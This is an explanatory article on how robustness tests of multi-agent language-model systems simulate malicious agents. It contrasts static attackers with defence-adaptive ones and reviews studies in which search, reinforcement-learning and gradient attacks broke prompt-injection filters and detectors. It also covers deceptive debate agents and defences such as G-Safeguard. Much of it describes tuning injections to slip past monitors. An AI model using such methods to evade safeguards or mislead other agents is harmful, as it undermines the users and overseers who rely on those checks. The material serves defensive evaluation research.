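# Static and adaptive attackers in robustness tests of multi-agent language-model systems

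## What are static and adaptive attackers in a group of language models?

A language model is a program trained on text that responds to text with text. In a multi-agent system, several language models work as agents on one task, exchanging messages to produce a joint answer or action. Developers build such groups partly because the members can correct one another. But a malicious agent, which an attacker controls and uses to work against the benign agents' task, can use the same messages to deceive the others. Researchers who propose a defence therefore put a simulated malicious agent into the group and count how often the group still succeeds. How well that count measures the defence's robustness depends on how good the simulated attacker is, and in particular on whether anyone tuned it to get past the defence.

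Suppose four agents debate a multiple-choice question. Three try to answer it correctly, and the fourth is instructed to argue for a particular wrong option. Without protection, the group often chooses a wrong answer. With a filter that makes agents disregard outlying messages, the group does about as well as it would without an attack, but this result alone doesn't show that the filter works.

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured this pattern in a simpler game, in which three benign agents try to gather at one position on a number line and a fourth, the insider, tries to keep them apart. The benign agents agreed in 45.8% of games without an attack and in 32.4% when the insider only followed a prompt. A filter called W-MSR, which discards outlying positions, raised the rate under that attack to 46.9%. With the filter on, the rate was 23.3% against an insider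 trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a numerical reward) to choose what to send. Ju and colleagues trained that insider without the filter and did not train one against it, so nobody knows how low the rate would go in that case.

### Debate, voting and critics

The usual form of debate goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Each agent first answers alone. In each later round, it reads the other agents' responses from the previous round and keeps or revises its own. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote typically decides the result. Versions differ in which responses each agent reads. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compares full exchange with a sparse network of neighbours and a centralised version, in which one agent merges the replies each round.

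Voting is debate with zero rounds, in which the agents answer independently and the most common answer wins. Choi and colleagues tested a small open model on seven benchmarks and found an average accuracy of 72% for a single agent, 74% for the best debate variant and 77% for a plain vote among five agents. A malicious agent in a plain vote can cast its own vote but cannot persuade the others, so a group can get much of the benefit of having several agents without exposing them to persuasion.

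An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns several answers into one, and voting is only one example. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes schemes that weight each vote by the confidence the agent reports. A malicious agent can report any confidence level. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies systems in which a manager agent splits a task into subtasks, sends each to a group of agents and merges their replies, for instance by having a language model summarise them. A malicious agent in such a system has to influence the manager's merging step, and its peers may never read anything it writes.

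*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) describes two critic arrangements, in which an agent reviews other agents' messages. A "Challenger" is an ordinary agent that, before doing its own task, judges whether an incoming message contains deliberate errors and labels it safe or unsafe. An "Inspector" is a separate agent that reads the chat history and each new response, and rewrites the response if it finds deliberate errors. To succeed against either one, a malicious message has to get past the reviewer and still mislead the agents that read it afterwards.

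Experimenters mostly report one of two figures. Benign-agent accuracy is the share of benign agents whose final answer is correct, averaged over debates. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches its goal. Wang and colleagues distinguish untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong result, from targeted attacks, which aim for a specific one. The two figures need not add up to 100%, because a benign agent that switches from the correct option to a wrong one the attacker didn't choose lowers accuracy without bringing a targeted attacker closer to its goal.

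Agents also make mistakes, and talk each other into mistakes, when no attacker is present. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, therefore track a flip rate. Among the questions that every benign agent first answered correctly, this is the share that at least one of them ends up getting wrong. An attack can show up in one measure but not in another. In one of their settings, a malicious agent raised the flip rate from 13.6% to 30.8%, while the share of answer changes that were harmful stayed just under 90%.

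### Four kinds of attacker in one debate

A static attacker follows a fixed strategy that its designer chose without considering the defence. In the example of four agents answering a multiple-choice question, the simplest static attack is for the fourth agent to post the same prepared argument for option C in every round, whatever the others write.

A reactive attacker is a static attacker whose messages respond to the conversation. The fourth agent is now a language model with a standing instruction to defend C. It reads the other agents' objections and writes new replies. Its instruction stays the same in every round and every debate, however many debates it loses, although the new replies can make it look as if the attacker is learning. Nilayam and colleagues use this type of attacker. They control the malicious agent entirely through its initial prompt, which commits it to a plausible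 wrong answer, and they hold it to the same message length and format as the other agents.

An optimised attacker is produced by search or training. Someone lets the fourth agent try many messages against a target system, scores the results and keeps what works. Ju and colleagues reward their insider when the benign majority settles on the chosen wrong option. Because attempts on the real system take too many resources, they do most of the training on a surrogate, a copy or model of the target on which an attacker can try out messages first. Their surrogate is a smaller language model trained on logged debates to reply as the benign agents would.

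The defence-adaptive attacker runs the same kind of search with the defence switched on, and knows how the defence works. If the debate has a filter, the surrogate has it too, and the attacker gets no credit for messages the filter removes. Wang and colleagues take this general approach, writing the attacker's goal as an optimisation problem that holds for any aggregation rule, so an attacker can put any new rule into the surrogate and search again. Wang and colleagues do this with the rule they propose themselves.

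An attacker can thus be highly optimised without being adaptive to the defence under test. The insider in *Persuasion from Within* was trained in several stages, but its developers say they never retrained it against any of the defences. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier optimised attacks for tuning messages to produce a desired output from a language model without accounting for the manager's rule for combining replies. For tests of single models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object in *The Attacker Moves Second* to the habit of running a generic attack algorithm from earlier work, unchanged, against a new defence.

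This matters because a defence changes which message works best. Against an undefended group, the most damaging message may be a bold one that a filter would remove at once, while a milder message may do less harm per reading but get through. Training without the filter favours the bold message. If that message then fails against the defended system, the test shows that one attack does not carry over, but reveals very little about milder ones. Success is more informative, because an attacker that beats a defence it never saw, as the learned insider beat W-MSR, shows the weakness without further tuning.

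### Measured and true robustness

Every robustness claim presupposes a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows, controls and can spend. Let A be the set of all attacks that the threat model allows, and S the smaller set that an experimenter actually tries. Write P(D, a) for the performance of a system with defence D under attack a, for instance the accuracy of the benign agents. Then:

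- measured robustness M(D) is the minimum of P(D, a) over the attacks a in S;
- true robustness R(D) is the minimum of P(D, a) over all attacks a in A.

Since S is a subset of A, the minimum over S can't be lower than the minimum over A, so M(D) ≥ R(D). Only sampling error can make a measured M(D) fall below R(D). Each value of P is estimated from a finite number of debates and can fall below the true value by chance. When an experimenter tries many attacks and reports the lowest result, that result is more likely to be too low. Rerunning the attack that produced it on new questions corrects for this error.

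The inequality gives the direction of the error but not its size. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use expected loss instead of accuracy and call the difference between the true risk and the risk under one particular attacker the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. One image classifier they tested had kept 75% accuracy in a replication of its original evaluation but fell below 10% under a stronger attack, so the gap was at least 65 percentage points. For another, which its developers had trained on attack examples, they could show only that the gap exceeded zero.

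The gap between static and adaptive attackers can even be zero. Choi and colleagues explain debate with a model in which agents count answers and ignore arguments. Every agent keeps a weight for each option, and each answer it reads, including its own, adds one to that option's weight. If all agents are benign, the expected belief in the correct option stays constant from round to round. If one of N agents is malicious, and all of them start with equal beliefs and read one another, each round in expectation multiplies the benign agents' belief in the correct option by 1 − 1/(W + N), where W is an agent's total weight before the round. With four agents and a starting weight of four, three rounds remove about a quarter of that belief. Every wrong answer adds exactly one, whatever the malicious agent writes, so a static attacker that always answers wrongly lowers the belief as far as any attacker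 can. Real language models do respond to arguments, which gives an attacker something to optimise.

Finding a stronger attack gives a lower bound on how much an earlier test overstated robustness. In the number-line game, testing with the prompted insider overstated the robustness of W-MSR by at least 23.6 percentage points, the difference between 46.9% and 23.3%. An upper bound is much harder to get because it requires either an exhaustive search of a small set of attacks or a proof that covers all of them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, prefer proofs where they exist, but point out that proofs for image classifiers generally hold only for a specific set of test inputs. Adding more attacks either lowers the measured robustness or leaves it unchanged, but doesn't show how much further a stronger attack could lower it. *Adversarial Frontiers*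 (2026) makes this criticism of the attack ensembles currently used for image classifiers.

Evaluators can also take the minimum case by case. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) and Carlini and colleagues both recommend taking the worst result for each test case over all the attacks and then averaging. The resulting score is never higher than the score under the best single attack, and it is lower when other attacks succeed on cases where that one fails. It suits a threat model in which the attacker may try several attacks on the same question. It is too pessimistic if the attacker gets only one attempt per debate and has to guess which attack to send.

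True robustness depends on the threat model. A larger attack budget, meaning more attempts, queries, training episodes or computing hours, enlarges A and can only lower R(D) or leave it unchanged. Nasr and colleagues set no cap on the budget, arguing that a defence cannot claim security based on computational difficulty if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. An attack that breaks the threat model's rules, such as one that rewrites the benign agents' instructions when only messages are allowed, may be worth knowing about but does not refute a claim of robustness under that threat model.

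### Other meanings of "adaptive"

The word has several established uses, and an attacker that is adaptive in one of them may be static in another.

In adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs designed to make models fail, "adaptive" usually means adapted to the defence. Carlini and colleagues speak of adversaries "adapted to the specific details of the defense". *Obfuscated Gradients* adds that the attacker starts once the defence is complete and must take into account any changes the defender makes afterwards. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, uses the word only for attackers who already know the defence, and reports that most evaluations of agents don't include such attackers.

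Other papers use "adaptive" to describe repeated attempts. The attacker in *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) revises its prompt after each failure and gradually learns the defence's weaknesses. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads, names the two ideas separately. Its "defense-adaptive" attacker knows the defence mechanism, while its "iterative-adaptive" attacker queries the target repeatedly and improves its text between attempts, sometimes over hundreds of queries for one task. *PIPETTE* attributes the first meaning to machine learning and the second to the security community, although Carlini and colleagues took the first from security as well.

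Knowing the defence and optimising against it are independent properties. Someone who has studied the filter's code may write a single tailored message and never revise it, while someone who knows nothing about the filter may send five hundred variants and keep the best. The defence-adaptive attacker defined above both knows the defence and optimises against the defended system. An attacker that queries the system repeatedly without that knowledge is an optimised attacker whose target happens to include the defence. It can be strong, but it may use many of its queries to discover facts that are already in the documentation.

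Distributed computing and cryptography use "static" and "adaptive" differently, to describe when an adversary chooses which members to corrupt. Corrupted members can commit Byzantine faults, meaning they may behave arbitrarily and even deceive others deliberately. A static adversary chooses its members before the protocol starts, while an adaptive one chooses them during the run, based on what has happened so far. The thesis *Multi-party Quantum Computation* gives the example of an adaptive adversary that waits for the players to elect a small committee to decide for them, then corrupts the committee.

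Agreement can take more rounds against an adaptive adversary than against a static one. *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) recalls that against a static adversary, n members can agree in on the order of log n rounds if somewhat fewer than a third of them misbehave. Against an adaptive adversary that corrupts t members, the known lower bound is on the order of t/√(n log n) rounds, which grows almost as fast as √n when t is a fixed share of the group. Ju and colleagues and Nilayam and colleagues fix the malicious seat before the first round of their debates, so even the best-trained insider is static by this standard.

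Adversaries in the same literature also differ in when they speak. *On the Round Complexity of Randomized Byzantine Agreement* (2019) calls an adversary "rushing" if it can read the honest members' messages from the current round before sending its own. This is impossible in debates where all agents write simultaneously, but if agents take turns, the last to speak has this advantage.

Another pair of terms comes from online learning, where an algorithm makes a decision every day and then suffers a loss chosen by an adversary. *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning* (2023) calls the adversary oblivious if it fixes the whole sequence of losses in advance, and adaptive if each day's loss may depend on the algorithm's past actions. A reactive debater is adaptive in this sense because it answers what the others have written, but for testing a defence it counts as static because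 its instruction never changes.

The theory also suggests a problem with recorded attacks. Learning algorithms are normally judged by regret, which compares their losses with those of the best fixed action on the same sequence. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) argue that this comparison is inadequate when the adversary reacts, because different actions would have led to different losses. They also prove that if the adversary's memory is unlimited, no algorithm that sees only the loss of the action it took can guarantee that a corrected form of regret grows more slowly than time. Replaying messages from an undefended debate to a defended group has the same problem, because the defended agents reply differently and a live attacker would have responded to those replies.

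### What the attacker may know

An attacker who controls an agent normally knows that agent's own model, instructions and task. Beyond that, threat models for groups of language models differ on a few points:

- The other agents' answers. Wang and colleagues test an attacker who sees all the benign responses as well as one who sees only those of its own agents, and treat the former as an upper limit on the threat. A vote shows the advantage. If two of three benign agents are right and the third has chosen B, a malicious vote for C changes nothing, while a malicious vote for B forces a tie.
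- The prompts. In the main experiments of Ju and colleagues the insider knows the standing instructions of the benign agents. They also reword those instructions after training, to see how far the attack depends on them.
- The aggregation rule. A developer may publish it for the sake of transparency. An attacker without it has to run the surrogate on a guess.
- The underlying model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish full access to a model's parameters, access to the probabilities behind its outputs, and access to the finished text alone. The insider in *Persuasion from Within* cannot inspect the benign agents' models, but it has logged conversations, and those suffice to train a surrogate.

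How much the attacker should be allowed to know depends partly on realism and partly on principle. Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the adversary knows everything about its design. They permit small secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker with query access cannot extract them. Random numbers generated fresh for each run meet both conditions. A hidden instruction to a critic agent is easy to replace, but an attacker who can send the critic many messages and see which ones it rejects may work out much of the instruction.

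## Why did adversarial machine learning stop trusting fixed attacks?

The practice of designing attacks for each defence comes from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. The standard method for making one uses the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. The attacker changes the pixels a little in that direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times, while keeping the total change within a set limit. Anything that spoils the gradient makes this procedure fail, even if many misclassified images still exist within the limit.

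### Hidden gradients

In 2018 ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted nine defences whose developers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the classifier. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* found that seven of them depended on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two defences trained the classifier on attack examples, and the new attacks did not overturn their developers' claims, although one claim was for only about 16% accuracy.

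One of the six was thermometer encoding. It replaces the brightness value of each pixel colour with a row of ones and zeros that records which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change in brightness usually crosses no threshold, so the code stays the same and the gradient is zero. At a threshold, the code jumps and the gradient is undefined. The developers knew that ordinary gradient attacks would fail on such inputs, so they built a special attack for them. The classifier kept 50% accuracy against that attack on a standard set of small images, with each pixel allowed to change by about 3% of its range.

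The attack in *Obfuscated Gradients* used the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer. To compute the gradient, it replaced the encoding's steps with a ramp, which has a usable slope. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, but following it through many small changes to an image still leads to misclassification. Accuracy fell to 0%, the same as without the encoding.

The developers had also trained a version of the classifier on examples from their own attack and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack cut this to 30%, well below the 47% reached by a classifier that used no encoding but was trained on stronger attacks. The developers' own results had already suggested that 80% was too high, because images made to fool a different classifier had lowered the accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access should do at least as well.

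Researchers responded by attacking their own defences before publishing them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with attacks designed for them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they selected from leading conferences. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues needed only well-known techniques, but no single attack worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that a strong attack cannot be produced automatically. Because they chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, their result does not show how often claims of robustness fail in general.

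### Twelve defences for language models

Research on language models largely went back to fixed attacks. It has concentrated on two threats. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other data that an agent reads while working for its user. Nasr and colleagues found that developers of defences mostly tested them on published lists of malicious prompts that had worked on earlier models, or ran only a cheap generic search. They retested twelve defences of four kinds:

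- Prompting. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage that its developers optimised to prevent harmful answers.
- Training. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Filtering. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate model to block suspicious text.
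- Secret knowledge. Data Sentinel and MELON watch for a signal that the attacker is not supposed to know about. MELON, for instance, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes any of the same actions.

Nasr and colleagues optimised their attacks against the defended systems in four ways. Gradient methods estimate which word fragments to swap. In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model writes a candidate, sees the response and a score, and tries again, five times per session. Training on many sessions makes it a better attacker. The search attack keeps a pool of candidates, has one language model rewrite them and another grade the results from 1 to 10, and stops after 800 queries. The fourth method was a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they chose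 the attack they expected to work best, using search against eight defences and reinforcement learning against the other four. They tried the gradient method on only one defence, RPO.

Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign the reported rate was 2%, and the search attack reached 96%. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also bypassed Data Sentinel every time. For seven defences that can be added to any model, Nasr and colleagues compared the search with a fixed attack template from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and travel tasks for agents:

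| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
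| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search showed that some apparently did. Its success rate was 75% without a defence and 47% with Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack's success rate did differ between defences, but it made PIGuard and MELON look perfect. PIGuard was the most resistant of the seven defences on that model, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

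Even with 800 queries, the search succeeded in only 69% of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both it and the competition covered, while at least one participant succeeded in each. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The comparison favours the crowd, since hundreds of people made independent attempts and the search ran only once per case. Still, the rates in the table probably understate how often an attacker with more time would succeed.

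The study has other limits. Its AgentDojo results rest on 80 cases. It did not test every defence on the same benchmarks, so the figures cannot be used to rank all twelve. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that plan an agent's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because in most of the study's cases an injected instruction could not have changed the plan. They note that such defences suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the study did not test a design that might have resisted its attacks.

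The difference between the table's columns comes only partly from fitting the attack to the defence. It also comes from having more attempts, since the fixed attack is a single template and the search could try up to 800 texts. Without a defence, the search typically needed 13 queries to succeed on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, come closer to isolating the second effect. They used gradient methods to find strings of text that make an agent obey an injected instruction, and tuned some strings without any defence and others against a particular one. One of the defences rejects text that a language model finds improbable, as tuned strings often are. Another rewords incoming text before the agent reads it. Tuning against the defence raised the success rate in all four comparisons,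 by 26 to 52 percentage points:

| Defence | Agent's model | Tuned without the defence | Tuned against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting improbable text | Vicuna-7B | 24% | 76% |
| Rejecting improbable text | Llama3-8B | 22% | 61% |
| Rewording | Vicuna-7B | 53% | 79% |
| Rewording | Llama3-8B | 8% | 54% |

Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences, and tailored attacks succeeded against each more than half the time. The string tuned against a defence was usually the most effective one against it. They used 100 test cases and two small models whose parameters the attacker could read, and they did not test combinations of defences.

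He, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found a smaller gap in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which tested seven defences, again covering prompting, filtering, secret knowledge and training. They compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive attack, whose text was revised based on the defended agent's behaviour. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points, and the average gap across the two models was 15.8 points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, which had looked best against fixed attacks, let through up to 50% of the adaptive ones.

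Part of that gap may come from the choice of cases. He and colleagues measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save computing time, measured the revised attacks on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. That selection would tend to raise the figure for the revised attacks, so 15.8 points may overstate how much the revision itself added. However, all six revising attacks saw only the agent's behaviour, and an attacker with access to the model's parameters might have done better.

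### Four ways to get a flattering result

These failures have different causes, and a larger attack budget cures only some of them.

Developers may tune a defence on the same attacks that they later use to test it. A filter trained on known injections learns their wording, which an attacker can change while keeping the same goal. He and colleagues argue that all four kinds of defence are weak because they check whether a text looks like an attack, when they should check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request. Adding optimised attacks to the training data does not necessarily help. The attacks that He and colleagues added had converged on two templates, and training on them raised the success rate of another family of attacks, which the model had not seen, from 25.7% to 30.7%.

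Attacks can also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Tramèr and colleagues examined a defence that combines several image classifiers. Its developers had reported 57% accuracy under attack, but the code took logarithms of very small numbers, which made the gradients unstable. When the researchers removed the unstable steps and used a more stable measure of error, accuracy fell below 20%. It fell below 5% when they repeatedly tried every wrong class as a target. Similar failures can occur with language-model agents. In the experiments of Zhan and colleagues, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text seemed to protect the agent built on Vicuna-7B unusually well. This was partly because the agent more often produced output in an invalid format, which prevented it from calling the tools needed to carry out the attacker's instruction.

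Sometimes an attack works as intended, but its objective doesn't account for the defence. A detector called "The Odds are Odd" adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores change. Standard attacks produce images that are either misclassified with abnormally high confidence or barely misclassified, and noise shifts the scores of both kinds more than it would for an ordinary photograph. The developers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image of another class and altered the attacked image until its scores matched that image's. Detection fell to 17%, and to 0% once they also required the scores to match after noise was added. Zhan and colleagues used a similar method against a prompt-injection detector, searching for strings that both steered the agent and looked harmless to the detector. The detector had caught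 61% of the original injections but caught 1% of the new ones aimed at the Vicuna agent.

Finally, the search may be too weak to find attacks that exist. "k-Winners Take All" is an image defence that sets all but the largest values in each layer of the network to zero, so that tiny changes to the image change the scores abruptly. Its developers reported 50% accuracy after attacks of 20 to 40 steps. A standard attack was still unreliable at 400 steps, because the gradient at any one point was a poor guide to the direction to take. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. This case overlaps with the incidental failures, since the defence hid its gradients, but it also shows that running an attack for more steps may not help if the gradient it follows is misleading.

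### From single models to groups

None of these four causes depends on images. A malicious agent, like someone who plants a prompt injection, writes text that another language model will read, and a developer can make the same mistakes when testing a group of agents. For example, someone might train a filter on logged debates in which the malicious agent followed one script, then test it on more debates with the same script. It is harder to predict how much that test would overstate robustness, since the gaps above range from a few points to nearly a hundred.

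Using several models does not by itself remove the problem. Three of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke combined several classifiers, and *Obfuscated Gradients* cites earlier work in which combining defences added little to the strongest one. But the combined classifiers all receive the same altered image, so one change can mislead all of them. In a debate, the question is usually unaltered, and the attacker controls only one of several answers. The image results are therefore more relevant to debates in which agents can persuade one another than to plain votes.

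Text is also harder to search than images. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but a word can only be replaced by another word, and small changes of wording can have large and unpredictable effects. Nasr and colleagues point out that one widely used gradient method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries each, to find a string of 20 word fragments. Simple programs found better attacks on images than people could, but people still beat the programs on text, at least in the 2025 tests. An automated attack's failure against a debate is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failure against an image classifier.

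Image attacks can also be checked in a way that attacks on debates cannot. An attacker who may change an image without limit can always turn it into a picture of something else, so an attack that still fails with no limit must be faulty. In a debate, a malicious agent free to write anything may fail because the other agents can work out the answer, and an experimenter cannot easily tell whether this happened or the attack was badly designed.

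An attacker's goal is harder to define in a debate because the debate lasts several rounds. Zhan and colleagues tuned their strings only for the agent's first action after reading them. In data-theft attacks on the Vicuna agent, which need a first action to fetch the data and a second to send it out, the tuned strings raised success at the first step from 48% to 90%, averaged over the defences. Among attacks that succeeded at the first step, success at the second rose only from 64% to 75%. Similarly, a message tuned to change minds in the next round may have lost its effect by the final vote. To avoid this, an attacker has to score whole debates, which takes far more computation per attempt than scoring one reply.

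Random outputs complicate both attacks and their measurement. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can win one debate and lose another. Some image defences are also random, and attacks on them average over many runs. One such defence randomly resizes and pads each image, and its developers had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. *Obfuscated Gradients* counted an attack on it as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy still fell to 0%. Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. Tramèr and colleagues found a classifier that misread even unaltered images 5 to 10% of the time, so an attacker allowed to resubmit the same image would eventually succeed. A malicious agent that gets only one debate per question cannot retry in this way.

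The largest difference is that benign agents in a debate can reply to the attacker and to each other. An image classifier can't do this, and the agents in the prompt-injection tests had no other agents to point out a suspicious instruction. A benign agent that finds the error in a malicious argument can explain it to the others, which may defeat a fixed message that would have fooled each of them alone. But those replies also show the attacker which objections to prepare for, and an agent that has been persuaded will repeat the wrong answer with no sign of where it came from. Only experiments on groups can show whether these exchanges narrow or widen the gap between fixed and tailored attackers.

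## How do multi-agent studies simulate a malicious agent, and what robustness do they report?

Experiments on defended groups mostly follow one pattern. Someone writes the malicious agent's instructions once, gives the agent a fixed place in the network and lets the discussion run for a few rounds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, put together a set of such attacks that several later studies reuse:

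- Prompt attacks. The agents answer questions from CSQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics). On CSQA and MMLU, the malicious agent receives a wrong answer and has to win the others over to it. On GSM8K, it has to contradict the other agents, even when they are right.
- Tool attacks. The output of a software tool contains a hidden instruction, taken from a collection called InjecAgent. The malicious agent picks out the instruction and passes it on, and the attack succeeds when other agents act on it.
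- Memory attacks. The experimenter inserts false passages into the malicious agent's memory, following an earlier method called PoisonRAG. The agent answers from those passages and tries to convince the others.

The prompt, memory and tool attackers are all static. The prompt and memory attackers are reactive, because they answer the other agents' messages, but their instructions never change. The tool attacker is closer to a plain script, because its job is to relay an instruction that someone else wrote.

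These attacks also involve little deception. The instructions for CSQA and MMLU present the wrong answer as certainly right, and those for the memory attack don't mention deception. A malicious agent given these instructions argues much like an honest agent that is mistaken. It has no reason to hide, time its attack or guess what a detector looks for.

Experimenters usually also fix the number of agents and how they are connected. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work in using eight agents and three attack instances. It arranges the agents in a chain, a tree, a star with one agent at the centre, or a random network.

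Wang and colleagues report the usual score, "attack success rate", but define it as the share of agents whose response is wrong or malicious. This includes ordinary mistakes, so "failure rate" is a better name. With GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain, the failure rate on CSQA was 29% before any agent had read another's message. A defence that brings the rate back to 29% has therefore undone the harm from the discussion, even though the figure looks high.

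### G-Safeguard

G-Safeguard tries to find the malicious agents and cut them off. It runs after every round of discussion, in three steps:

1. It represents the group as a graph, with a node for each agent and a link wherever one agent sends messages to another. A text-embedding model turns each agent's responses, and the messages on each link, into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning.
2. A graph neural network, a type of model that works on such graphs, combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that write to it. From the result it calculates a probability pᵢ that agent i is under attack.
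3. It removes all outgoing links of the agents it flags. In the next round a flagged agent can still read messages, but nobody reads what it writes.

Wang and colleagues trained the network on discussions they generated among GPT-4o-mini agents, labelling each agent yᵢ = 1 if it was under attack and yᵢ = 0 if not. Training minimises the average of −[yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] over agents and rounds, which penalises the network most when it is confident and wrong.

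The table gives failure rates for two models in the star network, before the discussion and after three rounds.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, before | No defence | G-Safeguard | Claude 3.5 Haiku, before | No defence | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CSQA | 29% | 49% | 29% | 26% | 57% | 30% |
| Prompt, MMLU | 19% | 30% | 20% | 21% | 43% | 20% |
| Prompt, GSM8K | 13% | 20% | 10% | 6% | 6% | 5% |
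| Tool | 3% | 40% | 4% | 7% | 17% | 25% |
| Memory | 10% | 14% | 11% | 12% | 47% | 36% |

With GPT-4o-mini, G-Safeguard returned the group to roughly its starting level, or slightly better. Its largest gain in the study was on CSQA with DeepSeek-V3 agents in a star network, where it cut the failure rate after three rounds from 74% to 29%. But under the tool attack on Claude 3.5 Haiku, more agents failed with G-Safeguard than without it in all four networks.

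The attack on GSM8K, like the fixed prompt injections on GPT-5 Mini, was too weak to test robustness well. Wang and colleagues ran it on five models in each of four networks. In half of those twenty combinations, the undefended agents made fewer errors after three rounds with malicious agents than they had made alone.

The detector also worked on groups it had not seen in training. Trained on groups of eight agents, it reduced the final failure rate in a group of 65 from 51% to 12%. In memory attacks on groups built from models other than GPT-4o-mini, its accuracy in identifying agents was above 75% in most cases. These tests changed the model, the network and the number of agents, but the malicious agents still followed the kind of instructions used to produce the training data, so the results are little evidence of how the detector would cope with a malicious agent that writes differently.

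Wang and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation. G-Safeguard can flag an agent only after examining messages, so some benign agents may already have been influenced by the time it cuts an attacker's links.

### CP-WBFT and the one-third bound

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of seven agents using its method, CP-WBFT, still reaches correct answers when six are malicious. The classical theory of Byzantine faults allows at most two in a group that size.

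Under the classical bound, n members can be sure of reaching agreement only if the number of faulty members, f, is less than n/3. To see why, take the smallest case, in which A, B and C have to agree on an order from A and one of the three may be faulty. B hears "yes" from A, but C tells B that A said "no". B can't tell whether A gave two different orders or C is lying. The same ambiguity can arise in any group where a third or more of the members may be faulty, unless members can sign their messages so that nobody can misquote them.

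CP-WBFT tries to get round this by giving more weight to agents that are more confident. Zheng and colleagues measure confidence in two ways. In the prompted version, each agent states a number from 0 to 1 along with its answer. In the hidden-layer version, a small classifier reads the model's internal activations while it answers and estimates whether the answer is correct. The agents then decide in two stages:

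1. Each agent looks at its neighbours' answers and adopts one that comes with higher confidence than its own.
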